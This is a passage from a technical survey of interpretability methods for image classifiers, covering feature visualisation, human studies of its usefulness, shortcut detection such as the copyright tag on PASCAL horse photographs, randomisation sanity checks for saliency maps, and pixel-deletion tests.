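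Most of these remedies are based on ordinary photographs and may not suit other kinds of image. *Human-Aligned Deep Learning* (Carloni, 2025) reports encouraging results from using activation maximisation to look for shortcuts in classifiers of everyday photographs, but on medical images, simple activation maximisation was not enough to give visual insight into the models.

### Real examples, caricatures and atlases

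Top-activating examples avoid these artefacts. A researcher can also look further down the ranking at images that activate the unit moderately, whereas optimisation normally shows only an extreme case. But rare patterns may be hard to find among thousands of common ones.

A caricature shows how a whole layer responds to one particular input. Let h(x) be the list of the layer's activations on image x, and let x₀ be the input of interest. The researcher optimises a new image to maximise

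h(x) · h(x₀)

The caricature objective multiplies each unit's activation on the new image by its activation on the original image, x₀, and adds up the results. Units that responded strongly to x₀ count most, so the new image exaggerates whatever the layer detected. A unit with zero activation on x₀ adds nothing to the total, so if a sticker detector is inactive on a goose photograph, the objective doesn't reward drawing a sticker in that photograph's caricature. Feature inversion is similar but aims to reproduce the layer's response without exaggerating it. Fel and colleagues used it to show what information from a photograph survives to a late layer of a transformer.

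An activation atlas summarises a layer's responses to a large collection of images. The researcher records the layer's activations on each image, usually at one position, and arranges these activations on a plane so that similar ones lie close together. The researcher then divides the plane into a grid, averages the activations in each cell, and synthesises an image whose activations match that average. The result looks like a map, with animals in one region and buildings in another.

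Averaging can hide rare responses. If a cell contains 1,000 images and a sticker detector has an activation of 8 on one of them and zero on the rest, its average activation is 0.008. If the sticker changes the layer's response enough, that image might fall in a separate cell, where the atlas could show the sticker clearly. This only works if the collection includes an image with the sticker and the researcher keeps cells that contain few images.

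### What a maximum leaves out

Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 on a common pattern and 8 on a rare one, and any activation above 5 changes the network's decision. Write c and r for how fully each pattern is present, from 0 to 1, and let the unit respond to the stronger signal:

a = max(10c, 8r)

The rare pattern changes the decision when r is above 0.625, so an incomplete version is enough. But the image that reaches the highest possible activation, 10, shows only the common pattern, with no sign that a second one exists. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues mention this criticism in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), giving the example of features that reach 70% of the maximum activation.

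The optimised picture shows the common pattern here because that pattern activates the unit more strongly. The optimisation does not use the dataset, so a pattern's frequency has no effect. If the rare pattern had an activation of 12, the picture would show it instead. If the unit added the two signals together, the best image would contain both. Activation maximisation therefore has an advantage over sampling for rare triggers that activate a unit more strongly than anything else does.

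Top-activating examples fail on this unit for a different reason. If 10,000 of a million images contain the full common pattern and 10 contain the full rare one, the 10,000 images that activate the unit most all show the common pattern. A person who instead looks at 50 random images from the 10,010 that change the decision has about a 5% chance of seeing the rare pattern.

Repeating the search from other starting points may help, since a run can stop at a local maximum that shows the rare pattern. Carloni used random variation between runs to reveal different facets of what a network had learnt. For this to work, the researcher has to keep the weaker results as well as the best one.

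A diversity term makes the search look for differences directly. The researcher optimises several images together and subtracts a penalty for similarity. With two images, the objective is

a(x₁) + a(x₂) − λ·S(x₁, x₂)

where S runs from 0 for completely different images to 1 for identical ones. Two copies of the common pattern score 20 − λ. One image of each pattern scores 10 + 8 = 18, assuming the two have nothing in common. The second option is better once λ exceeds 2.

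However, the pictures may differ in something other than their pattern. Suppose the search finds the common pattern in another colour, with an activation of 9.5 and a similarity of 0.2 to the original. Together, the two versions score 19.5 − 0.2λ, which is higher than 18 as long as λ is below 7.5. At λ = 5, the researcher would get two colours of the common pattern and might reasonably think they had seen the unit's full range.

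*Feature Visualization* measures similarity by which channels of a layer are active together. For each image it calculates a table of numbers

Gᵢⱼ = Σ layer[x, y, i] · layer[x, y, j]

summing over all positions (x, y), and it penalises the cosine similarity between the tables of different images. In one case, the ordinary optimised picture suggested a unit that detected the tops of dogs' heads. The diverse pictures included some without eyes, which pointed to fur texture instead. Real examples broadly confirmed this, and they included a spoon with a similar colour and texture. Another unit turned out to respond to cats, foxes and cars.

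The diversity term succeeds in these cases, but the article also reports that it can add unrelated details, such as eyes. A person who sees an odd feature in one of the pictures can't tell from the picture alone whether the feature activates the unit or only makes the pictures differ. They can test this by pasting the feature into ordinary images and measuring the unit's activation.

Görgün and colleagues' method, VITAL, separates patterns by grouping real image patches and making a picture for each group. For one channel, MACO produced a single confusing image, while VITAL produced separate images of a mattress and a race car. They grouped 1,000 patches. In the example above, the 1,000 most activating patches would all show the common pattern, so grouping them would not recover the rare one.

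### Whether people can predict a unit's response

Until 2020, researchers judged feature visualisations of units inside a network mostly by how they looked. Borowski and colleagues tested them by asking people to predict a unit's response. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, either all synthetic or all natural. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate the unit more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

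Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second. Natural images helped more than synthetic ones, though both helped. In the first experiment, people also gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster with natural images. The second experiment included both experts and laypeople, and the experts did no better.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether synthetic images are better than natural ones at showing what causes a unit to activate, rather than what merely accompanies the cause. The participants, 323 crowd workers and two of the researchers, saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square over a different part, and judged which copy activated the unit more. Synthetic images gave almost no advantage over natural ones, and neither was much better than no reference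 images at all.

| Task (chance level 50%) | Synthetic images | Natural images | No reference images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two photographs, first experiment | 82% | 92% | close to chance |
| Choose between two photographs, second experiment | 72% | 91% | not tested |
| Same, with only one reference image | about 65% | 73% | not tested |
| Choose between two covered copies of a photograph | 68% | 66–67% | 60% |

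Natural examples may have an unfair advantage when the test images are natural too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how units behave on natural inputs. That is reasonable for typical behaviour, but their test reveals little about rare patterns, because the correct answers came from among the photographs that activated the unit most. For the unit with two patterns, those photographs would all show the common one, so a person could score 100% without knowing that the rare one existed.

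*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks. Natural images were again more helpful, in every network, and participants who saw them were right around 80% of the time. Larger and more accurate networks were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet, the old network used in the earlier studies. Accuracy also fell sharply when the test photographs produced less extreme activations. A rare failure may well depend on a less extreme activation, like the value of 8 in the example.

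These studies tested the Fourier-based method from 2017 or close variants of it, and newer methods do better. Fel and colleagues gave 174 people a similar task with covered photographs, using class scores from three networks. MACO pictures multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2 to 2.5 compared with no pictures, while the older method made no significant difference. Görgün and colleagues tested 42 people on nine units inside a network. Accuracy was 95% with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the older method.

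In another study by the same researchers, 58 people rated how well synthetic pictures matched real images that activated a unit. VITAL scored best, but that is partly because it constructs its pictures from the statistics of such images. None of these newer studies had a group that saw only natural examples, so they don't show whether synthetic pictures now work as well.

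## Copyright tags on horse photographs: a fault that saliency maps exposed

One of the clearest successes of saliency maps involved PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs labelled for 20 kinds of object. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared two classifiers on it. One was a deep network trained on ImageNet and then on PASCAL photographs. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that is not a neural network. It measures the edges in small patches of an image, summarises how the patches differ from typical ones, and passes the summary to a linear classifier.

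The deep network and the Fisher vector classifier seemed to recognise horses about equally well. Their average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks horse pictures above the rest, was 81.6% and 80.5% respectively. Saliency maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted the horse for the deep network, but for the Fisher vector classifier they highlighted a copyright tag in the bottom-left corner of the photograph.

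In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) report that about a fifth of the horse photographs carried such a tag. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. When the researchers edited the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's answer hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". These are single examples, but across the test set the Fisher vector classifier also found a considerably larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones, while the tag made little difference to the deep network.

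Unlike the snow rule in the wolf and husky experiment, this fault was not planted. It was hard to see from the outputs because the tag helped the classifier get the benchmark's horse photographs right. Saliency maps of those ordinary, correctly classified photographs led the researchers to a mistake on a car with a horse website's tag, a kind of picture they were unlikely to see in the benchmark.

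The tag was on a fifth of the horse photographs, so a person who looked at maps for just 14 of them, chosen at random, would have a 96% chance of seeing at least one with the tag.

Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons why only the Fisher vector classifier had the fault. It summarises eight areas of the image separately, including each quarter, so a mark that is always in the same corner gets its own set of numbers. The deep network had already learnt what similar animals look like from ImageNet, which has classes for zebras and sorrel horses.

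### Sorting the maps automatically

Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to avoid reading saliency maps one by one. It sorts the maps for a class into groups of similar maps, so that a person can look at a few from each group.

The computer makes a map for every image in the class, shrinks each map to 20 by 20 cells, and links it to the k maps most similar to it. For n images, k is log(n). Let wᵢⱼ be 1 if maps i and j are linked and 0 otherwise, let W be the table of these values, and let D be a diagonal table with the number of links each map has. The groups show up in the eigenvalues of

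L = D − W

because, for any list v with one number per map,

vᵀLv = Σ wᵢⱼ(vᵢ − vⱼ)²

where the sum counts each pair of maps once. It is zero only when linked maps always have the same number. Suppose there are five maps, with links among the first three and a link between the last two. The lists (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1, 1) both give zero, so L has two eigenvalues of zero, one per group. Real groups usually have a few links between them, which makes these eigenvalues small instead of zero. The researcher therefore looks for a sudden jump after the first few. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of L so that they could compare classes of different sizes.

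For the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps, SpRAy found four groups:

- horses with riders
- hurdles and other show-jumping scenery
- tags on upright photographs
- tags on wide photographs

When the researchers ran the same analysis on the photographs themselves and on the deep network's maps, the eigenvalues indicated only one group in each case. Although the tag was present in the photographs, it stood out only in the maps of the classifier that used it.

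SpRAy also found a fault in the deep network that the researchers had missed when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand. The network needed square images, so the developers had padded them by copying the border pixels. In aeroplane pictures, this usually added plain blue strips, which the network had learnt to treat as evidence of an aeroplane. Replacing the strips with random noise lowered the aeroplane score, and adding sky-blue strips to pictures without aeroplanes raised it. The network did not depend mainly on the strips, which may be why the fault was hard to spot by eye.

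### How small a group SpRAy can find

Lapuschkin and colleagues don't give a minimum group size, but their settings imply one. With natural logarithms, k is 7 for a class of 1,000 images. SpRAy then links each map to seven others, so a group needs at least eight maps to have no links outside it. With 10,000 images, k is 9 and the minimum is ten. If a fault affects one image in 10,000, SpRAy would link its single map to nine maps that don't show the fault. The map might still look odd in a plot of all the maps, but someone would have to notice it.

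SpRAy can miss a misleading feature even when a large group of images shares it. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), Anders, Weber and colleagues trained ten networks to read handwritten digits. For each network they chose one digit and gave a distinctive colour to 20% of its images, the same share as the horse tag. SpRAy separated the coloured images clearly for six of the ten digits. Some of the other four networks had barely learnt to use the colour, but the one for the digit 8 often mistook other digits in that colour for an 8, and SpRAy did not reveal this.

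Anders and colleagues also ranked the 1,000 ImageNet classes by how cleanly each class's saliency maps separated into groups. The ranking led them to a watermark on photographs of garbage trucks and to mannequin heads in photographs of stoles. They checked part of the ranking by hand and found that a high rank was a strong sign of a shortcut, but a few of the lowest-ranked classes had shortcuts too.

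Recent studies, including *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025), still use SpRAy. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested it on datasets in which very few images went against the shortcut. It struggled with this imbalance and with complex features, though they knew of no broadly suitable alternative except labelling the images by hand.

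### Barlow and Salient ImageNet

*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) introduces Barlow, a method that starts with a network's mistakes. It describes each image using units from a second network, trained to resist small changes in the input. The units of such networks tend to be easier for people to interpret. For each class, Barlow picks the 20 units that carry the most information about whether the first network is wrong. It then builds a decision tree, at most three questions deep, that splits the images into groups with different error rates. To show what a unit responds to, it displays the images that activate the unit most, heat maps, and versions of the images altered to increase the unit's activation.

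In one case, the network under study was wrong on 30.9% of the photographs of purses. Barlow split these photographs by the activation of a unit that responded to buckles. When the activation was low, the error rate was 41.8%, and this group contained 64% of all the mistakes on purses. These figures imply an error rate of about 21% for the remaining purses. Because a buckle is a real part of many purses, Singla and colleagues describe this as the network giving too much weight to a relevant feature. The split shows a correlation, so an engineer would still have to test whether missing buckles cause the mistakes.

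Barlow ranks groups by their error rate multiplied by their share of all errors, so rare failures rank far down the list. An ImageNet class has about 1,300 training images, so the network made about 400 mistakes on purses. Suppose only one purse image has a sticker, and the sticker always causes a mistake. The sticker group has an error rate of 100% but accounts for only one mistake in 400, so its score is 0.0025. The group without buckles scores 0.42 · 0.64 = 0.27, about a hundred times as much.

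Singla and Feizi (2021) point out in *Salient ImageNet* that Barlow also misses a spurious signal if it leads to correct answers on every available image. They therefore chose units without looking at mistakes. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they took the five units that contributed most, on average, to the class score of a network resistant to small changes in the image. Online workers looked at pictures for each unit and judged whether it responded to the object itself, a separate object or the background. They judged 160 of the 1,160 units to be spurious, and 93 classes had at least one spurious unit.

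The workers saw only five top-activating images per unit. A second study found that their judgments also held, with 95% accuracy, for the 65 training images in the class with the highest activations. Singla and Feizi could therefore mark spurious and relevant regions on 52,521 images and test ordinary networks by adding noise to those regions. For the class "drake", noise in the region of any spurious feature lowered one network's accuracy by more than 40%, while noise on any relevant feature lowered it by less than 5%. Across four standard networks, noise in spurious regions lowered accuracy about as much overall as noise in relevant ones.

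The noise test is important because the units come from a different network from the one being tested. But Singla and Feizi's method of choosing units makes rare failures harder to find because, as in an activation atlas, averaging hides a unit that is active on only a few images.

### Shortcuts in models that others build on

Developers often train a foundation model on a large collection of data and then build many classifiers on it, all of which can inherit its shortcuts. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) built a COVID-19 detector on PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. But the X-rays came from two collections, and in the more varied one the detector wrongly flagged 40% of the patients without COVID-19.

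To find out why, they used BiLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that shows which pairs of regions in two images make the model's representations of them similar. For pairs of COVID-19 X-rays, much of the similarity came from written annotations on the images. This analysis did not require information about which collection an X-ray came from.

The researchers then applied BiLRP to three general-purpose models. CLIP relied partly on a logo in photographs of garbage trucks, and all three models responded to the people in photographs of fish. They measured the effect by changing the test data so that the shortcut no longer helped.

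| Model | Change to the test data | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Logo added to every truck | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| SimCLR | Only fish photographs with people, with classes rebalanced | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins (unrelated to Barlow) | Same as for SimCLR | 83.1% | 75.6% |

An ordinary classifier was generally more stable under these changes. The drops are modest, so the shortcuts affected only some of the models' answers.

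### What made the horse tag easy to find

The horse tag was visible, stayed in one small area, appeared in the available data and recurred often. People could also tell immediately that it had nothing to do with horses.

Saliency maps are less useful when a fault is spread over the whole image. Kauffmann and colleagues studied a detector of manufacturing defects that relied partly on very fine detail throughout the image. Ordinary maps marked some scattered parts of the background as important but did not show why. The researchers had to separate the images into coarse and fine detail to find the cause. When they switched to a better method of shrinking the images, which removed some of the fine detail, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Singla and Feizi likewise warn that their method may miss signals that heat maps cannot show, such as a person's gender.

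People also have to recognise that the feature is irrelevant. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) notes that a person must still decide whether an unusual group of maps reflects a valid strategy. In Anders and colleagues' analysis of swimming trunks, the two most distinct groups contained good examples of the class, and the third contained the shortcut, bare male chests. A copyright tag is much easier to judge, but the researchers who found it were experts in saliency maps. Controlled tests with planted signals are needed to show whether other users would notice one.

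A rare failure may have a trigger that is as easy to see and judge as the copyright tag. A sticker, for example, is visible, covers a small area and is obviously irrelevant to whether a picture shows a goose. But the trigger of a rare failure seldom recurs, and it may not be in the data at all. If the tag had been on one horse photograph in 10,000, a few dozen random maps would almost certainly not have included it. Maps of the other photographs would probably not have helped, because when Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the tag out of a photograph, the bright area in the corner disappeared and the rest of the map stayed the same.

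Shortcuts that arise naturally are probably easier to find than other faults because a model gains little from learning a rare shortcut. Anders and colleagues found rounded corners on a few stole photographs, but adding such corners to every test image had little effect on the network. An attacker who plants a trojan, however, can make a model learn a trigger that is absent from normal data. Anders and colleagues note that such triggers are usually no longer in the dataset after training, which would leave SpRAy with no maps of the trigger to group.

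## Randomised networks: does the saliency map depend on the model?

In the horse example, saliency maps highlighted a copyright tag for one classifier and the horse for the other, so the maps depended on the classifier. Someone with maps from only one network can't make that comparison, and their maps might show what the network has learnt or little more than what is in the photograph.

Adebayo and colleagues designed two tests of whether a saliency map depends on the model. In one, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, and in the other, they trained a network on wrong labels. Each time, they checked whether the map changed. If the map stays the same, it can't help anyone find a fault in the trained weights, because a network without those weights produces the same map.

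### Random weights

The main experiment used Inception v3, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet. Adebayo and colleagues divided it into 17 blocks and randomised them one after another, starting with the block that produces the class scores and ending with the one that takes in the pixels. After each step, they made a new map of the same photograph and compared it with the original. Randomising a single layer and leaving the others trained gave similar results.

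One of their measures was Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the pixels in each map by score and compares the two rankings. If dᵢ is the difference between pixel i's two ranks and n is the number of pixels, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

The result is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They calculated it once with the signs of the scores and once with absolute values, which ignore whether a pixel counted for or against the class. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches, and HOG similarity, which compares the directions of the edges in the two maps. Gradient maps of 50 photographs scored close to zero on all these measures when compared with random noise.

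Keeping or dropping the signs of the scores can change the result. Suppose five pixels have scores of (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) in the trained network and (−1, 2, 3, 4, −5) in the randomised one. The absolute values are identical, so their rank correlation is 1. With the signs included, the ranks in the second map are (2, 3, 4, 5, 1), the squared rank differences add up to 20, and ρ = 1 − 120/120 = 0. A picture that shows only the strength of each score would look the same for both networks.

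Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not change, however many blocks were randomised. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. A bird was still recognisable in their maps after several blocks were randomised, and the correlation of the absolute values reflected this. But the signed correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

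Adebayo and colleagues took a network that estimates children's ages from X-rays of their bones and made a guided backpropagation map of one X-ray. They then replaced all the network's weights with random ones and made the map again. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable, so a doctor could not have learnt from the first one what the trained network was using to estimate the child's age.

### Shuffled labels

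For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to predict the shuffled labels with more than 95% accuracy. A network can do this only by memorising the images, and its accuracy on new images is no better than guessing. The researchers then compared the saliency maps of these networks with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

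Plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially. Grad-CAM maps also changed, breaking up into more separate regions. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input maps changed mainly in sign, and the shape of the handwritten digit was still clear. Guided backpropagation maps looked somewhat different but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Someone could easily have mistaken these maps for evidence that the network recognised digits, which it could not do.

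The background of these images is black, so its pixels always score zero with gradient times input, or with Integrated Gradients from a black baseline. Only the digit can appear in the map. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports the same effect in a network trained on shuffled labels to over 98% accuracy, where a 3 was still visible in the gradient-times-input map. The paper's own method, which keeps only selected pixels from that map, removed the 3.

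### Edge detectors

An edge detector is a simple image-processing program that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no network and no training data, so it would fail both tests. Yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looked strikingly similar to some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. The edges often trace the object that the classifier names, so a person who expects the network to use the object may see the outline as confirmation.

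Networks can pick out edges without any training, as Adebayo and colleagues show for a network with one convolutional layer. A row of six pixels, (2, 2, 2, 7, 7, 7), illustrates why. Suppose a network multiplies each pair of neighbours by the weights (−1, 1), adds the two products, applies a ReLU and sums the results. Only the pair at the jump from 2 to 7 gives a positive number, so the gradient with respect to the pixels is (0, 0, −1, 1, 0, 0). If the weights are (−2, 1) instead, the gradient is (0, 0, −2, 1, 0, 0), which highlights the same two pixels.

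Not all weights do this. With (1, 1), every pair is active and the gradient is nearly uniform. But a real layer has many sets of weights, and some will respond to edges even if they are random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks, though they don't prove it. They also cite a 2018 mathematical analysis by Nie, Zhang and Patel, which found that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image.

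### Tasks on which guided backpropagation passes

A saliency method can depend on the network and still produce similar maps for a trained and an untrained one. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a trained network should use it and an untrained one may respond to it too. Even a perfect method could then highlight the digit for both networks. Many ImageNet photographs also have a single object in the centre.

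In the language of causal inference, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the network learns and which images the researcher uses. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average the difference between the trained and random maps over several tasks that could involve the same image:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · P(t | x)

Here S is the saliency map, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and P(t | x) is the probability of the task given the image. The original test includes only natural tasks, such as naming the digit.

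They then built tasks for which they knew what the map should show:

- **Half-deleted digits.** They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. On intact digits, its guided backpropagation maps differed clearly from those of a random network.
- **Digits with added shapes.** They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each image, then trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy, and guided backpropagation highlighted the addition for one and the digit for the other.
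- **Pairs of photographs.** Each image contained two small photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. After training, guided backpropagation highlighted only the relevant photograph. For a random network, it highlighted both.

These results refute the general claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model. The evidence is a set of example maps without similarity scores, but the differences are large. The bone X-ray result still stands. On that task, the map looked the same with and without training, so it was useless for studying the trained network, even though the method works elsewhere. It makes sense to repeat the test on the network and task in question instead of relying on a method's general record.

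Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation should depend on the model, but they doubt that the test is strict enough to help choose between methods, since both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed their version of it.

### When a good map should stay the same

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by how much their maps change when the network is randomised. They blurred the highest-scoring regions of each map and measured how far the network's output fell. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, guided backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, although it had done worse than all three in the randomisation test. They acknowledge that this measure of faithfulness is also imperfect, because blurring produces unnatural images.

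One reason for the conflict is that noise does very well in the randomisation test. For a patch in two maps A and B, the structural similarity index is

SSIM = [(2μ_Aμ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] · [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

where μ is the mean, σ² the variance, σ_AB the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. If a method ignored the network and drew random noise each time, σ_AB would be about zero and the similarity would be very low. The method would pass with an excellent score. Speckled gradient maps benefit from the same effect.

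In other cases, a faithful map should stay much the same because randomisation changes the network less than it seems to. If the top layers are random but the lower layers still don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake can't affect the output, and a faithful map should leave it dark before and after. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, ResNet-34, many class scores and the map stayed close to what they had been.

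Strong activations also tend to remain influential when the weights are random. Suppose one group of units has activations ten times as large as those of another group of the same size. If the strong group's total contribution to a neuron is positive, the weak group's contribution has about a 3% chance of exceeding it, according to a formula derived by Binder and colleagues. Regions that are bright in the original map may therefore stay bright after the weights are randomised.

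The arguments about lower layers and skip connections matter less when every layer is random, as in the bone X-ray example. Binder and colleagues don't dispute that changing the weights should affect the map. They recommend using the similarity score only to decide whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. They also cite a reply in which two developers of Integrated Gradients argue that their method passes if the comparison includes the signs. It does pass by the signed correlation, but a user who looks at an unsigned map will not see the difference.

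### How researchers use the test in 2026

Recent papers still randomise weights, but many compare the maps in several ways. Zimmermann and Loho randomised the last three layers of the VGG16 network. Their results include SplitLRP, their own version of layer-wise relevance propagation.

| Method | HOG similarity | Signed rank correlation | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.188 | 0.416 | 0.353 |
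| Integrated Gradients | 0.303 | 0.102 | 0.584 |
| SplitLRP, at an early layer | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.471 |

The SplitLRP map hardly changed according to two of the measures, but it changed more than the Integrated Gradients map according to SSIM. Zimmermann and Loho acknowledge that SplitLRP is insensitive to these layers and treat the test as one diagnostic among several.

*qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a similar conflict between measures. It describes an image transformer for medical scans that produces its own explanation map. After full randomisation, the brightest 10% of patches in the new and original maps overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Yet the two maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which suggests almost no change. Cosine similarity is misleading for smooth maps with no negative values. For example, the lists (10, 11) and (11, 10) have a cosine similarity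 of 0.995, though they rank the two patches in opposite order.

Other versions of the test compare more than two maps. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which studies explanations of weather forecasts, randomises a model five times. It compares the trained model's map with the random models' maps, and also with the input, to check that the map is not just a copy of the weather data. It repeats this for 50 random predictions and for the 50 with the largest errors. The results for Integrated Gradients were stable across predictions. Including the largest errors makes the test more useful for studying failures, though it covers only errors already in the researchers' data.

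*Playing the Network Backward* compares the calculation behind the map as well as the map. If Π_A and Π_B give the share of the output score that layer-wise relevance propagation sends back along each path in two networks, the distance between the calculations is

H = √(1 − Σ √(Π_A · Π_B))

which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no path in common. In one image transformer, randomisation moved the calculation about as far from the original as two random networks are from each other. The map still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original. The method was following different paths, but much of that difference disappeared when it added the paths up into one score per pixel. A person looking at the map sees only the sum.

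A map that depends more on the weights also does not necessarily highlight the right place. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) studied 11 networks on pet photographs and chest X-rays. Pretraining made the maps depend more on the learned weights, but it did not consistently make them agree better with the regions people had marked.

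### The dead salmon

The problem extends beyond saliency maps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for chance matches.

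The paper analyses a version of BERT, a language model, with completely random weights. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the model's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews, predicts better than chance whether a review is positive, although the model has learnt nothing. The paper also cites studies in which other methods produced plausible explanations of random networks. The methods include sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features, and searches for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a task.

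As a remedy, it proposes a statistical test. The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B random versions of it, and measures how well each explanation fits with a statistic T, such as the probe's accuracy. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks with T at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Probes for sentiment beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but at no layer did they differ significantly from probes on random versions. Probes for parts of speech did so only at the middle layers. Much of this information is already in the words and survives random layers, so a probe can find it even if the network has computed nothing useful.

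In a test on place names, probes predicted map locations from the word representations alone, before any further processing. Random layers made these predictions worse. By its final layers, the trained model clearly outperformed the random versions, so comparing a model with random versions can support a finding as well as reject one.

To apply this test to saliency maps, the paper suggests letting T measure how well the scores match the effects of changing the features. Random noise would then fail, which fixes one weakness of comparing maps by similarity. But a perfectly faithful method could fail too. In a linear model, gradient times input exactly predicts the effect of setting a feature to zero, whether the weights are trained or random, so every random network would tie with the trained one and p would be 1.

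A deeper problem, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, is that several explanations can fit the same evidence. In the paper's example, two internal units, A and B, both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. An explanation that mentions only A predicts every output correctly, and so does one that mentions only B. To see that both are incomplete, someone has to change values inside the network, for instance by setting A to 1 when the input is 0. Comparing the network with random ones would not reveal this. This matters for rare failures because explanations that agree on all the available inputs may disagree on an input nobody has tried.

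### A fault that the test cannot see

A method can pass the randomisation test and still miss a fault completely. The two-input network from earlier, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 10·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.9), has a gradient of (1, 0) at the ordinary input (0.5, 0.2). Replacing its weights with arbitrary ones might give

−0.3x₁ + 2·ReLU(0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.1)

whose gradient at the same input is (0.7, 0.8). The map has changed, so the method passes. But if someone removes only the fault, leaving f = x₁, the gradient is still (1, 0). The map distinguishes the network from a random one but not from a version without the fault.

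Randomisation destroys everything the network has learnt, while a rare fault may involve only a few weights and not affect how the network handles ordinary inputs. Sarpong and Commey call the two tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative. A pass shows that the map depends on the model. To find out whether the map would reveal a particular fault, researchers have to compare networks with and without the fault, or change the feature that triggers it and see whether the map changes.

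## Breast MRI scans: testing saliency maps by changing pixels

Randomisation tests change the network and check whether the saliency map changes too, but the usual test of faithfulness changes the image instead. If a map highlights the pixels a classifier relies on, removing those pixels should make the class score fall quickly.

### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes pixels in order of their saliency scores, highest first, and records the class score after each step. The result is the area under the curve of class scores. A smaller area means that the class score fell faster and the map is better.

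For example, a classifier gives "goose" a score of 0.9, and the computer removes a tenth of the photograph at each of three steps. With the map's ranking, the score falls to 0.5, then 0.2, then 0.1. The area is the average height of the curve:

area = [(0.9 + 0.5)/2 + (0.5 + 0.2)/2 + (0.2 + 0.1)/2] / 3 = 0.40

Removing pixels in a random order might give scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, for an area of 0.67, so the map's ranking did better than chance.

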